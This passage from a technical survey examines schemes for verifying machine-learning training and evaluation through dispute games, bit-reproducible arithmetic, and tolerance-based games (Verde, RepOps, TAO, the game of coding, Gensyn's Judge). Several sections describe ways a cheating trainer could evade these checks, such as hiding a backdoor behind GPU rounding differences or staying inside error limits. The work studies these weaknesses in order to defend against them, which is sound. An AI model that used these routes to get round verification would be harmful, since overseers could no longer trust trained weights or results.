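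Merging trainers only if they have committed to the same complete run, using a computation hash, would close the gap. The necessary parts already exist. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer and the auditor each have a Merkle root over all their checkpoints before the search begins, though the scheme uses these roots only for a dispute between two parties. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer commits to every training step, with fingerprints designed to keep the record short. Arun and colleagues mention BoLD, which merges claims in this way, but as a possible model for rewarding trainers.

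Gensyn's later description of Verde does include a single Merkle tree over the hashes of all training steps. But the providers compare their outputs first, and the description does not specify whether they send the tree's root with those outputs. The description allows more than two providers per task, but its step-by-step account covers only two and gives no rule for merging.

When a task goes to two providers, a simpler attack is to control both and have them return the same false result, so no dispute begins. An attacker with 900 of 1,000 registered providers would control both in 81 percent of tasks if the system picked them at random. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Verde needs plenty of trainers who are unlikely to collude. Gensyn already uses Verde in Judge, its system for checking evaluations.

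*Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud et al., 2026) won the Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. Its title emphasizes reproducible arithmetic, and the award notice mentions no new rule for more than two trainers. Until one appears, it is safest to treat Verde as a game for two trainers, at least one of whom is honest.

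## Making honest training runs agree bit for bit

In Verde, as in the games for rollups, the referee rules against a party whose result differs from the correct one by even a single bit. But with ordinary training software, two honest trainers can run the same program on the same data with the same random seed and get different weights.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores a floating-point number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds almost every result to fit. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

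Each entry in the product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU divides the sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. How it divides the work depends on the number and size of its computing units, so different GPU models add in different orders. Even a single GPU may give different results from one run to the next if its threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In a cluster, the GPUs also add up their gradients (the corrections to the weights), and the order of addition changes with the number of GPUs.

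Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different platforms.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine with the same settings, but not on a different type of chip. Srivastava and colleagues trained two small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same seed and deterministic settings. The weights from the different GPUs moved further apart as training went on.

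### How the game convicts an honest trainer

Suppose trainers A and B are both honest but use different GPUs. The referee traces their dispute to an operator very early in the run, where their outputs differ in the last bit. It then runs that operator on its own chip. If the result matches A's, the referee rejects B. If it matches neither, both trainers are wrong by the referee's standard.

A cheating trainer could exploit differences between GPU types. Suppose A uses the same type as the referee, trains correctly for 900,000 steps and then plants a backdoor, while B trains honestly on a different type. The referee checks only the first step where their results differ, which is probably step 1. A's result there matches the referee's, so B loses and nobody examines the step with the backdoor. One honest trainer is therefore no longer enough to ensure that cheating is caught.

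The defence against Sybils in BoLD and Cartesi's tournaments depends on honest parties all posting the same claim, so rounding differences would undermine it too. A hundred honest trainers with different hardware might post a hundred different claims, and each trainer would have to dispute the others' claims.

The simplest remedy is to make everyone, including the referee, use the same GPU model, software and cluster layout. This excludes any honest party with other equipment.

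### RepOps fixes the order

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, makes every chip add in the same order. Its matrix multiplication works like this:

```
for each row i of A:               (in any order)
    for each column j of B:        (in any order)
        sum = 0
        for k = 1 to K:            (always in this order)
            sum = sum + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = sum
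```

The entries of C don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once and has to work in sequence only within each entry. Only a large matrix has enough entries to keep the GPU busy. For large matrices, RepOps took about 35 percent longer than the standard routine on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and 60 to 70 percent longer on an RTX 3090. At a dimension of 256, it took about 200 percent longer.

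Arun and colleagues measured the following extra running times for whole models, compared with the standard software.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (low-rank fine-tuning only) |

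On the A100, training Llama-1B took 1.67 times as long as usual. DistilBERT slowed down more, partly because its matrices are smaller and partly because it uses several operators the team had not optimized.

This version of RepOps supported only FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format, and only one GPU per run. None of the test GPUs had enough memory for full training of the 8-billion-parameter model in that format. The comparison also leaves out part of the slowdown, because the standard software ran in FP32 too, while large training runs normally do most of their arithmetic in much faster formats of 16 bits or fewer.

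### Recording the doubtful roundings

Srivastava and colleagues let the chips add in any order and try to remove the resulting differences afterwards. The trainer calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after each layer of the network. The order of addition usually affects only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes the differences.

Rounding fails to make runs agree when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two possible rounded values. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with 32-bit sums rounded to 16 bits. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders gives almost identical 32-bit sums, but one rounds up to 23.390625 and the other rounds down to 23.375.

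The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded such results up or down, and an auditor who repeats the run copies those choices. For results that are not close to a halfway point, the trainer records that the auditor should round as usual. Copying the direction there could give the auditor a different number, because two GPUs may get values just above and just below the same 32-bit number. Rounding to the nearest takes both values to that number, but one is rounded down and the other up.

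With this method, runs on all three types of GPU matched exactly. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. After compression, the log took up 18 to 20 megabytes per training step for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, and 91 to 96 megabytes for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters. A million GPT-2 steps would produce about 18 terabytes of logs. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer has to log far more because nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting.

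Arun and colleagues object to the size of the logs and to having to calculate in a higher precision than the model uses. They also point out that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra bits.

A dishonest trainer can also choose which way to round some results. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use. If n results fall near a halfway point, the trainer can pick from 2ⁿ versions of the model, or about a million for n = 20. All of these versions come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer could not insert a backdoor of its choice this way.

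The larger problem for a dispute game is that each rounding log is specific to one trainer's run. Two honest trainers working independently would keep different logs and get different weights, each correct according to its own log. Honest parties would then have no single true claim to defend, and an attacker could post many slightly different claims that all pass the audit. Rounding logs therefore work when an auditor later checks one trainer, but not in a dispute game that anyone can enter.

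### From one GPU to 48

In 2026, Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to clusters and used it to train the 1.6-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier on 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. They fixed the order in which the GPUs add up their gradients, first within each machine and then between machines. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so every chip produces the same one. Where chips handle a case differently, RepOps makes them all match the least capable one. For example, every chip treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero because Apple's GPUs do.

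An auditor can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The device does the work of each GPU in the cluster in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, so they propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

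Without hashing, the cluster processed 217,500 tokens per second, 5.2 times slower than the 1,136,000 that optimized standard software reached with the same model. On a single machine, the reproducible version was 6.8 times slower. The team had already reduced the slowdown by doing most matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers. With BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower than the standard one on a single machine.

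Communication between machines also takes longer as the cluster grows. Adding up a block of gradients took 13 percent longer than with NVIDIA's standard library on two machines, and 3.5 times as long on six. The method works best when the number of machines is a power of two, so six is an unfavorable case. But even with a power of two, the number of exchanges grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, and each exchange carries the whole block. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs in 2,048 machines would need 11 exchanges.

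### Exact sums in four bits

Fixing the order of additions gives identical results only if all chips round each addition in the same way. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that chip makers round intermediate results differently in the fastest low-precision formats. In those formats, even RepOps' fixed order would give different bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

They avoid rounding inside the sum by using MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a common scale. The possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, multiplied by the scale. If all blocks have the same scale, every product is a whole number of quarters, and none exceeds 144 quarters. The chip adds the products in FP32, which can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. A sum of 100,000 products is at most 14.4 million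 quarters, so the chip never rounds, and any order gives the same result.

In practice the scales differ, and a sum that mixes large and small scales may need more than the 24 bits that FP32 provides. CertiSum therefore estimates an upper limit for each sum from a few statistics about the rows involved. If the limit is low enough, it keeps the chip's fast result; otherwise it recalculates the sum exactly by a slower method. In a test on web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 percent of the results.

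Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using one GPU and then four. The weights and optimizer records matched to the last bit. With the chip makers' own routines, the training losses on the two brands differed from the first step onward, typically by about 1 percent and at one point by 20 percent. In a separate test on AMD chips, changing the number of GPUs and the division of work between them four times during a run did not affect the result.

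On the larger inputs they tested, exact training steps took 12 to 60 percent longer than steps in a similar 4-bit version with ordinary rounding, but were still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 steps. This slowdown is much smaller than the factor of 5.2 in Donaghy and colleagues' run, although nobody has yet shown that it stays this small on more than four GPUs.

### What laboratories already do

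Developers also want repeatable runs for debugging. If a run goes wrong after three weeks, engineers can find the cause more easily when they can reproduce the fault exactly. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *OpGuard*, a University of Michigan and ByteDance project by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, uses bit-for-bit comparison to debug production training runs. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* explains how to turn on deterministic training in AMD software.

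*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model family, describes deterministic routines for every stage from pre-training to use. The models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. During training, many GPUs send results for the same expert to one place, and the order in which they arrive can change the sum. DeepSeek fixed this by setting the order of the tokens in advance and giving each sending GPU its own part of the memory. It reports "minimal performance overhead".

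The reported slowdown from determinism varies with the part of training measured. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 percent for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that determinism can reduce the speed of attention's backward pass alone by up to 38 percent in FlashAttention-3, a widely used routine, and 25 percent in FlashAttention-4. The scheduling method in *DASH* makes the deterministic version of that pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

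Megatron Core's low figure applies only to repeatability on the same hardware and layout. DeepSeek's aims are debugging, stability and consistency between training and use, none of which requires another maker's chip to give the same bits. Its training also rounds some gradients up or down at random. Donaghy and colleagues note that another machine can repeat such rounding only if it generates the same random numbers. A trainer with an identical cluster could probably use these deterministic modes in a dispute game, but a regulator or rival with different chips could not rely on them.

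### How far this is from a leading model

Donaghy and colleagues' run took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is about 2,600 times higher. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 340 times as many GPUs as their run. Rhyner and colleagues' comparison between AMD and NVIDIA covered only about 820,000 tokens, while the longer run covered 400 billion.

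Developers also divide the work of training large models in more ways. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to pre-training the company's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, describes a run that uses 768 GPUs by default, divides the layers into 12 consecutive stages, and spreads the experts over groups of 32 GPUs. Neither of the two cross-hardware demonstrations used a mixture of experts.

If the measured slowdowns held at full scale, a run that would normally cost $100 million would cost each trainer about $520 million with Donaghy and colleagues' method and $112 million to $160 million with CertiSum. The first trainer also has to accept the slowdown before knowing whether anyone will dispute the result, because a run can't be made reproducible on other chips afterwards unless its rounding was controlled from the start.

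## Two schemes that accept approximate agreement, TAO and the game of coding

Making runs agree bit for bit slows training and requires honest parties to adopt special software before the run begins. TAO and the game of coding instead let honest results differ slightly, within a set limit. TAO is a dispute game that checks whether an operator's output is close enough to the correct one. The game of coding accepts a set of reports if they lie close together, without looking for the error. This tolerance weakens the Sybil resistance of both schemes. TAO's finest checks need a committee with an honest majority, and a single Sybil can block any result in the game of coding.

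### TAO's search for the faulty operator

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check inference by models whose weights are available to the checker. The model's owner first publishes Merkle roots of the weights, the operator graph and the error thresholds for each operator. A proposer runs the model with ordinary GPU software, puts up a bond and posts a hash that commits it to the input and output. Anyone can rerun the model, and a challenger whose output differs by more than the thresholds allow can open a dispute.

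In an ordinary dispute game, the referee looks for the first place where two hashes differ. Honest parties using different GPUs may get different hashes almost everywhere, so TAO uses hashes only to bind the proposer to the values it computed. In each round, the proposer cuts the disputed part of the graph into N consecutive pieces and commits to the tensors that enter and leave each piece. The challenger recomputes the pieces and names the first one whose output differs from its own by more than the thresholds allow. By naming that piece, the challenger accepts all earlier pieces and therefore the named piece's inputs.

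The test models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. With two pieces per round, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run. With 12 pieces, a dispute over the language model BERT-large took about three rounds.

### Two limits on rounding error

Yao and colleagues test the last operator against two limits. The looser one comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, one operation changes its result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. When a chip adds n numbers, the total error is at most about

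(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values).

For 4,097 numbers, the factor in front of the sum is 1/4,096, or 0.024 percent. An error that large would require every rounding to go as far as possible in the same direction. If rounding errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel, and a smaller factor of about 4u√(n − 1) holds with at least 99.93 percent probability. In the example, that is 0.0015 percent, which is 16 times tighter. Yao and colleagues recommend this probabilistic version.

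The second limit comes from measurement. The researchers ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of NVIDIA GPU, and recorded how much each operator's outputs differed between each pair of GPU types. They then set the thresholds at three times the largest differences they measured. For BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the measured errors and the theoretical bounds were both typically around 0.00001.

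The proposer must prove to the referee that its output lies within the theoretical bound, and loses without a vote if it cannot. Yao and colleagues expect this test to catch crude cheating, such as running a smaller model. If the output lies within the bound but exceeds the measured thresholds, a committee reruns the operator and votes.

### Tampering within the limits

A cheat could change many operators slightly, keep each change within its limit and still alter the final answer. Yao and colleagues tested this on three models, with an attacker who knew every limit and used the model's gradients to find the most effective changes. An attack counted as successful if it changed the predicted class or next token to a chosen target. The ranges in the table cover five groups of targets, from likely to very unlikely under the unaltered model.

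| Limit on each operator | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds still stopped every attack when loosened by another factor of three. They also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. This is good evidence that the thresholds resist the attack Yao and colleagues tried, although a better search might succeed. They used the fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion, only to measure costs.

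TAO's software settings added 0.3 percent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, far less than the RepOps library adds to similar models. But TAO's tests all used 32-bit arithmetic. The common BF16 format rounds about 65,000 times more coarsely, so the error thresholds might have to be much looser. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new chips or software may produce differences that exceed the old thresholds and trigger disputes against honest proposers.

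Their economic argument fits routine jobs best. If a smaller model saves the proposer one dollar and checks catch 5 percent of false results, a penalty above 20 dollars removes the incentive to cheat. They assume that careful tampering doesn't pay because finding the right changes costs far more than the fee for the job, but a developer whose product launch depends on an evaluation has much more than a fee at stake.

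### A committee that somebody has to choose

The committee stops the attacks that succeed against Qwen3-8B under the theoretical bound alone. Yao and colleagues assume that most committee members are honest. They call the members "sampled participants" but do not explain who belongs to the pool, how the draw works or what prevents one party from registering many times. In their attack study, they assume that only the proposer is dishonest and that it cannot influence the draw. They do not analyse collusion among members.

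Suppose the referee draws a committee of seven at random from a pool of 1,000. An attacker with 300 Sybils in the pool gets a majority about one time in eight, and an attacker with 900 gets one more than 99 percent of the time. A larger committee lowers the first attacker's chance of a majority but raises the second's. TAO's last step therefore needs somebody to control who enters the pool.

The committee's pay could also distort its verdicts. TAO sends some unchallenged results to a committee at random. The members receive a fee if they clear the result, or a share of the proposer's penalty if they convict. Yao and colleagues require only that both payments exceed the members' costs. If the share is larger than the fee, members earn more by convicting an honest proposer than by clearing one.

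A regulator with a few types of GPU could do the committee's work itself, because it would only have to run one operator. That would remove the problem of Sybils on the committee, but the parties would have to trust the regulator.

TAO's rules for challengers may also have a gap. As Yao and colleagues describe them, the referee accepts the whole computation if the disputed operator passes its test. A dishonest proposer could then challenge itself under a second name, steer the search to a correct operator and have its false result accepted. Yao and colleagues do not discuss this attack, which resembles one that Kalodner and colleagues identified in 2018. The referee could prevent it by counting a failed challenge only against the challenger, but it would then have to stop Sybils from delaying the result with repeated failed challenges.

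### Why training is harder

Yao and colleagues tested TAO only on inference. They suggest extending it to training by committing to a checkpoint after every step, finding the first wrong step, and then searching that step for the wrong operator.

Srivastava and colleagues found that honest training runs on different GPUs drift apart. After 500,000 steps, an honest challenger's weights could differ from an honest trainer's by far more than the error of any single operator. The challenger could avoid this by restarting from each of the trainer's checkpoints and checking each interval separately. A dishonest trainer could still add a small, permitted error at every step. If it increased a weight by one part in a million each time and nothing in the training corrected this, the weight would nearly triple over a million steps. Yao and colleagues found that errors do not build up from one operator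 to the next within a single run of a model, but this is weak evidence about how errors behave over a million training steps.

Generating text raises a similar problem because a tiny difference in scores can change which token the model picks, and all later text may then differ. Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for near-ties, such as picking the alphabetically first candidate among those whose scores are within a set margin of each other. Two honest runs could still differ on whether a candidate almost exactly at the margin counts as a near-tie.

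### The game of coding with two reports

On many decentralised networks, a participant earns a fee only if the client accepts its result. An attacker who wants to mislead the client also needs its result to be accepted. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) builds a game on this shared interest. The paper comes from coding theory, which studies how to recover data from partly corrupted copies. Recovery normally requires more good copies than bad ones.

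A collector wants a number it cannot compute. It asks two parties, one honest and one dishonest, without knowing which is which. The honest report may be off by up to Δ because of rounding or approximation. The collector announces a tolerance η, accepts the reports if they differ by at most ηΔ, and takes their midpoint as its estimate. It never sets η below 2, because two honest reports can differ by 2Δ.

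Suppose the true number is 100, Δ is 1 and η is 4. The honest report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 99 and 101. The attacker knows the true number but not the honest report. It picks a distance and, with equal probability, adds it to or subtracts it from the true number, so that the collector cannot correct for a known bias.

| Attacker's distance from 100 | Chance of acceptance | Typical error of an accepted estimate |
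|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.53 |
| 3.5 | 75% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 4.5 | 25% | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0% | none accepted |

(The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.) These are the largest errors the attacker can cause at each chance of acceptance. When honest errors are spread evenly and η is at least 8/3, the largest mean squared error at acceptance probability α is

Δ² × [(η + 2 − 2α)³ − (η + 2 − 4α)³] / (24α).

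The attacker's choice depends on how much it values acceptance. The collector chooses η first, as a program on a blockchain would, and anticipates the attacker's response. In one of Akbari Nodehi and colleagues' examples, the collector highly values getting an answer. With η = 2, it would accept 37 percent of the time, with a typical error of 1.4. It prefers η = 6.75, where it accepts 81 percent of the time, with a typical error of 3.2.

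In another example, the attacker cares less about acceptance and the collector cares more about accuracy. The collector then sets η = 2, and the attacker responds with reports that are too far off, so the collector never accepts anything.

### A thousand Sybils do no better than one

In a second 2024 paper with the same main title, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues allow any number of dishonest reports alongside one honest report. The collector accepts if the highest and lowest reports differ by at most ηΔ, and uses their midpoint as its estimate. They prove that the collector's best tolerance, the attacker's payoff and the collector's guaranteed payoff are the same as with two reports.

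Suppose the true value is again 100 and η is 4. The honest party reports 99.5 and a Sybil reports 103, so the estimate is 101.25. Adding another 998 Sybils at 103, or anywhere between the two reports, would not change the estimate. A Sybil at 99 would lower it to 101, which is closer to the truth. If Sybils occupy both ends, the honest report lies between them and the midpoint tends to move towards it. The proof generalizes this by showing that the attacker loses nothing by having all its Sybils copy the one furthest from the truth.

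The collector has to use the midpoint. With 999 Sybils at 103, the average would be almost 103 and the median would be 103.

The limit on error does not depend on the attacker's motives. An accepted midpoint is at most ηΔ/2 from the honest report, which is at most Δ from the truth. The error therefore cannot exceed (η/2 + 1)Δ, or 3 in the example, however many Sybils take part. The assumption of a rational attacker matters for whether the collector gets an answer at all.

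### What the result assumes

The error in honest participants' reports must be symmetric and bounded, and everyone must know its distribution. The attacker's payoff must rise with both the error and the chance of acceptance. The collector's payoff must not rise as the error grows, or fall as the chance of acceptance grows. In the 2024 papers, the attacker and the collector also know each other's payoffs.

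Those payoffs leave out the number of fees. If the collector pays for every accepted report, an attacker with 999 Sybils can compute the answer once and collect 999 fees. The theorem shows that Sybils do not increase the error, but they could still make the system very expensive.

The attacker also must not know the honest party's error in advance. This condition is doubtful for neural networks, because rounding errors are often repeatable on the same type of GPU. An attacker with the same type of GPU could compute the honest report exactly and place its own report just within the tolerance. In the example with η = 4, the collector would then always accept, and the typical error would rise from 1.53 to 2.52.

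In a 2026 tutorial, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues explain that a collector who prepares for one honest report may end up worse off if there are several, because the attacker adapts. Whether this happens depends on the collector's and the attacker's payoffs.

### From single numbers to training

Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) lets the collector find a good tolerance without knowing the attacker's payoffs. The collector tries several tolerances, observes how often it accepts at each one, and works out the error from the known relation between acceptance rate and error. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) also counts the losses from poor choices made while the collector is learning. The 2026 tutorial leaves open whether an attacker who plans ahead could mislead the collector early on so that it learns the wrong tolerance.

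*Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) lets the attacker adapt its strategy to the true answer and proves that the attacker gains nothing by doing so. In this version too, the attacker cannot see the honest error.

*Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the two-party game from single numbers to lists of numbers, such as gradients. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to training. In each round, the collector sends the workers the current weights, and they return gradients. If all the gradients are close enough together, the collector combines them and updates the weights. Otherwise, it leaves the weights unchanged and tries again.

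A wide tolerance gives fast progress at first, but the attacker's errors eventually stop the model from improving. A narrow one rejects many updates but ends with a better model. *VISTA* therefore starts with a wide tolerance and narrows it as training proceeds. This schedule beat fixed tolerances on a small test function and on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues also prove that training converges at the same asymptotic rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

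The proof assumes that accepted gradients are correct on average. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor would push the weights in a particular direction, which breaks this assumption. The attacker in *VISTA* also considers only the current round, whereas a backdoor takes planning over many rounds. The 2024 Sybil theorem doesn't automatically carry over either, since it covers only single numbers. *VISTA* covers any number of workers but allows the collector to average their reports, which gave Sybils an advantage in the simpler game.

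### Finding a wrong operation or limiting the error

A successful challenge in TAO ends with a particular operator, its inputs and an output outside the permitted range. The referee knows who posted that output and can take their bond. Rounding cannot explain an output that breaks the worst-case bound, but if the output exceeds only the measured thresholds, the verdict depends on how reliable the committee is.

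The game of coding does not identify who lied. If the reports differ too much, the collector rejects them all, and both the honest party and the attacker lose their fees. In return, the collector can decide at once, without a challenge period or a second round of messages. The 2026 tutorial presents this speed as an advantage over dispute games. TAO shows that dispute games can handle approximate computation, at least for inference, although the tutorial argues that they cannot.

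The larger weakness is that anyone can force a rejection. One Sybil can block the result by submitting an absurd report. It loses only a fee and can repeat this whenever the collector retries. BoLD and Dave limit how long an attacker with a given budget can delay a verdict, but the game of coding has no such limit and relies on the attacker wanting a result. A developer who expects a bad evaluation result may prefer no result, and so may a rival who wants a verification agreement to fail.

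Limiting the average error also suits some results better than others. It is a weak guarantee for a model's weights, because a small change that plants a backdoor still counts as a small error, but it may be all the collector needs for a benchmark score. For example, if one of the reports is honest, honest evaluations fall within one point of the true score, and the collector accepts reports that differ by at most two points, then an accepted score is within two points of the true score.

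## Checking evaluation results with competing parties

An evaluation consists of many short, separate computations, whereas each step of a training run depends on the step before it. The model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and neither affects the next question. If two parties report different scores for the same test, they can exchange lists of hashes with one entry per question. The referee then picks any question where the lists differ.

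Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and one party reports a score of 71 percent and the other 74 percent. If every answer is either right or wrong, they disagree on at least 30 questions, and the referee needs to check only one of them. It can rerun that question using about a thousandth of the compute needed for the full evaluation, or let the parties narrow the dispute to one operator, as in Verde. Gensyn points out that checking an answer takes less time than writing it, because a language model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass.

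Sybils gain little when the dispute is over evaluation results. A list of hashes commits a party to every answer, so the referee can treat parties with identical lists as making one claim. If the referee reruns the whole disputed question, there is no finer level of the dispute at which a Sybil could lose on purpose. A thousand false lists would lead to at most a thousand disputed questions, and rerunning those takes as much computation as running the test once more.

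### What the parties have to record

The referee can repeat a question only if the parties have fixed everything that affects the answer. Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so the record must include the random seed and the sampling settings as well as the weights and the prompt. Even then, the seed may not be enough to repeat a single question, because if all questions use one stream of random numbers, the numbers for question 412 depend on the length of the previous 411 answers. REE, Gensyn's software for reproducible inference, lets an application reset the random state before each answer so that others can repeat that answer separately.

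If a model does the grading, the record should also include its weights, prompt and settings. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* objects to graders available only through a company's online service, because the company can change them without notice and nobody else can reproduce their verdicts.

Tools are harder to deal with because some, such as web search, may return different results each time. Gensyn advises applications to save the exact output of every tool, along with the time and any source content, and to give the model the saved output during a replay. This makes the model's part of the computation repeatable, but a developer who invented a helpful search result would still pass the check, because the replay doesn't show that the web page ever contained the saved text.

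The parties also need to keep the original software. One update to REE changed the last bits of a common operation's output, and another changed how some models split prompts into tokens. Honestly reported results from older versions may therefore fail a check with the current version.

### Gensyn's Judge

Judge applies Verde to evaluations in which a model gives the verdict. The providers first agree on the judge model and its input. At least two of them then run the whole task, and Verde traces any disagreement to a single operation. Gensyn's compiler may split or merge operations to make them faster, so it labels each one with its place in the original model so that the parties can refer to the same operation during a dispute.

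Gensyn first used Judge in a game where AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while evidence arrived step by step. Judge then decided the outcome from the complete evidence. The betting models came from RL Swarm, a test project that Gensyn no longer maintains.

The next use was Delphi, a prediction market. Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* describes an early version that resembled an ordinary benchmark. Competing models answered questions drawn from a pool, a judge model scored them over several rounds, and traders used test tokens to bet on the winner. A real-money version opened in April 2026, according to *Innovations in Prediction Markets* by the crypto trading firm FalconX. This version lets people create markets on many other subjects, such as sports and politics.

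Gensyn's *Settling a Market* explains how the creator of a market settles it on the test network. The creator chooses the judge model and writes the prompt in advance. After trading closes, the creator looks up the relevant facts, adds them to the prompt, runs the model in REE, and submits the outcome and the receipt from the run. The receipt contains the prompt, settings and output, along with their hashes, and identifies the exact model version.

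The steps include no second provider, challenge period or referee. Anyone can rerun the job and discover a false result, but the procedure gives them no way to overturn it. REE also offers a quick check that only recomputes the hashes in the receipt. This check can't detect an output that the creator made up and hashed correctly, so a sceptic has to rerun the model.

Even an accurate rerun depends on the facts the creator supplied. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a market on whether oil will pass $120 a barrel. The creator enters a price of $107, and the model outputs no. A receipt based on a false price would pass the same check. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says that creators keep a position in their own markets, which gives them a reason to cheat. They could also pick the most favorable of several runs unless the rules fix the seed and sampling settings.

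Creators on Delphi may choose an ordinary commercial model instead of reproducible judging, so activity on Delphi is weak evidence that Judge works under pressure. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Delphi's contracts, but the components that Gensyn lists as reviewed handle pricing and trading, not the judge model. REE supports open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some of its components are proprietary, so an outsider who reruns a job relies on Gensyn's software, and a fault in that software could produce the same wrong answer on every machine.

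### Refereed learning

Judge can settle what a known model outputs for a known input. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers a referee who wants to know which of two models is more accurate but can only send them inputs and see their outputs. Ordinary refereed delegation doesn't fit this problem because accuracy depends on the true answers to a huge number of possible inputs.

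Their example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. To find the true answer for one case, a laboratory may have to make and purify the proteins and then image them with an electron microscope. The referee, or "learner", can run very few such experiments, while the two provers, one of whom is honest, can run many.

Let L(h) be the loss of model h, meaning its average error on inputs from a chosen distribution. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the share of wrong answers. In an (α, η, β)-refereed learning protocol, the learner picks a model h such that

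L(h) ≤ α × min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η

with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the dishonest prover does. If α = 1 and η = 0.05, for instance, the chosen model's error rate is at most five percentage points above the better model's.

The simplest protocol has α = 1. The learner draws random inputs and asks both provers for the true answers. If the provers disagree, the learner picks one disputed input, runs that experiment itself, and uses only the answers of the prover who was right. It then counts each model's errors and picks the model with fewer.

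Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that about 2,400 inputs are enough for η = 0.05 and β = 0.05. Suppose model A is wrong on 240 of them and model B on 384. The dishonest prover wants B to win, so it gives false answers for 150 protein pairs on which A was right and B was wrong. By its count, A made 390 errors and B made 234. The learner tests one of those 150 pairs, catches the lie and discards all of that prover's answers. The honest prover's answers show that A is better, and the learner has done one experiment instead of 2,400.

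The next table shows how many true answers the learner must obtain for itself, ignoring constant factors. The one-prover method comes from earlier work by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff.

| Help available | Answers the learner must obtain | With η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No prover | 1/η² | 10,000 |
| One untrusted prover | 1/η | 100 |
| Two provers, one honest | 1 | 1 |

To catch a single prover that lies about only 1 percent of the inputs, the learner has to include about a hundred inputs whose answers it already knows. If there are two provers and one is honest, the learner can instead check the inputs on which their answers differ.

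Canetti and colleagues consider two provers, but the same method should work with one honest prover among many. Each experiment would then eliminate at least one dishonest prover. But if every Sybil lied about a different input, 1,000 Sybils could force the learner to run 1,000 experiments. A bond from each prover equal to the cost of one experiment would cover the expense, though not the delay.

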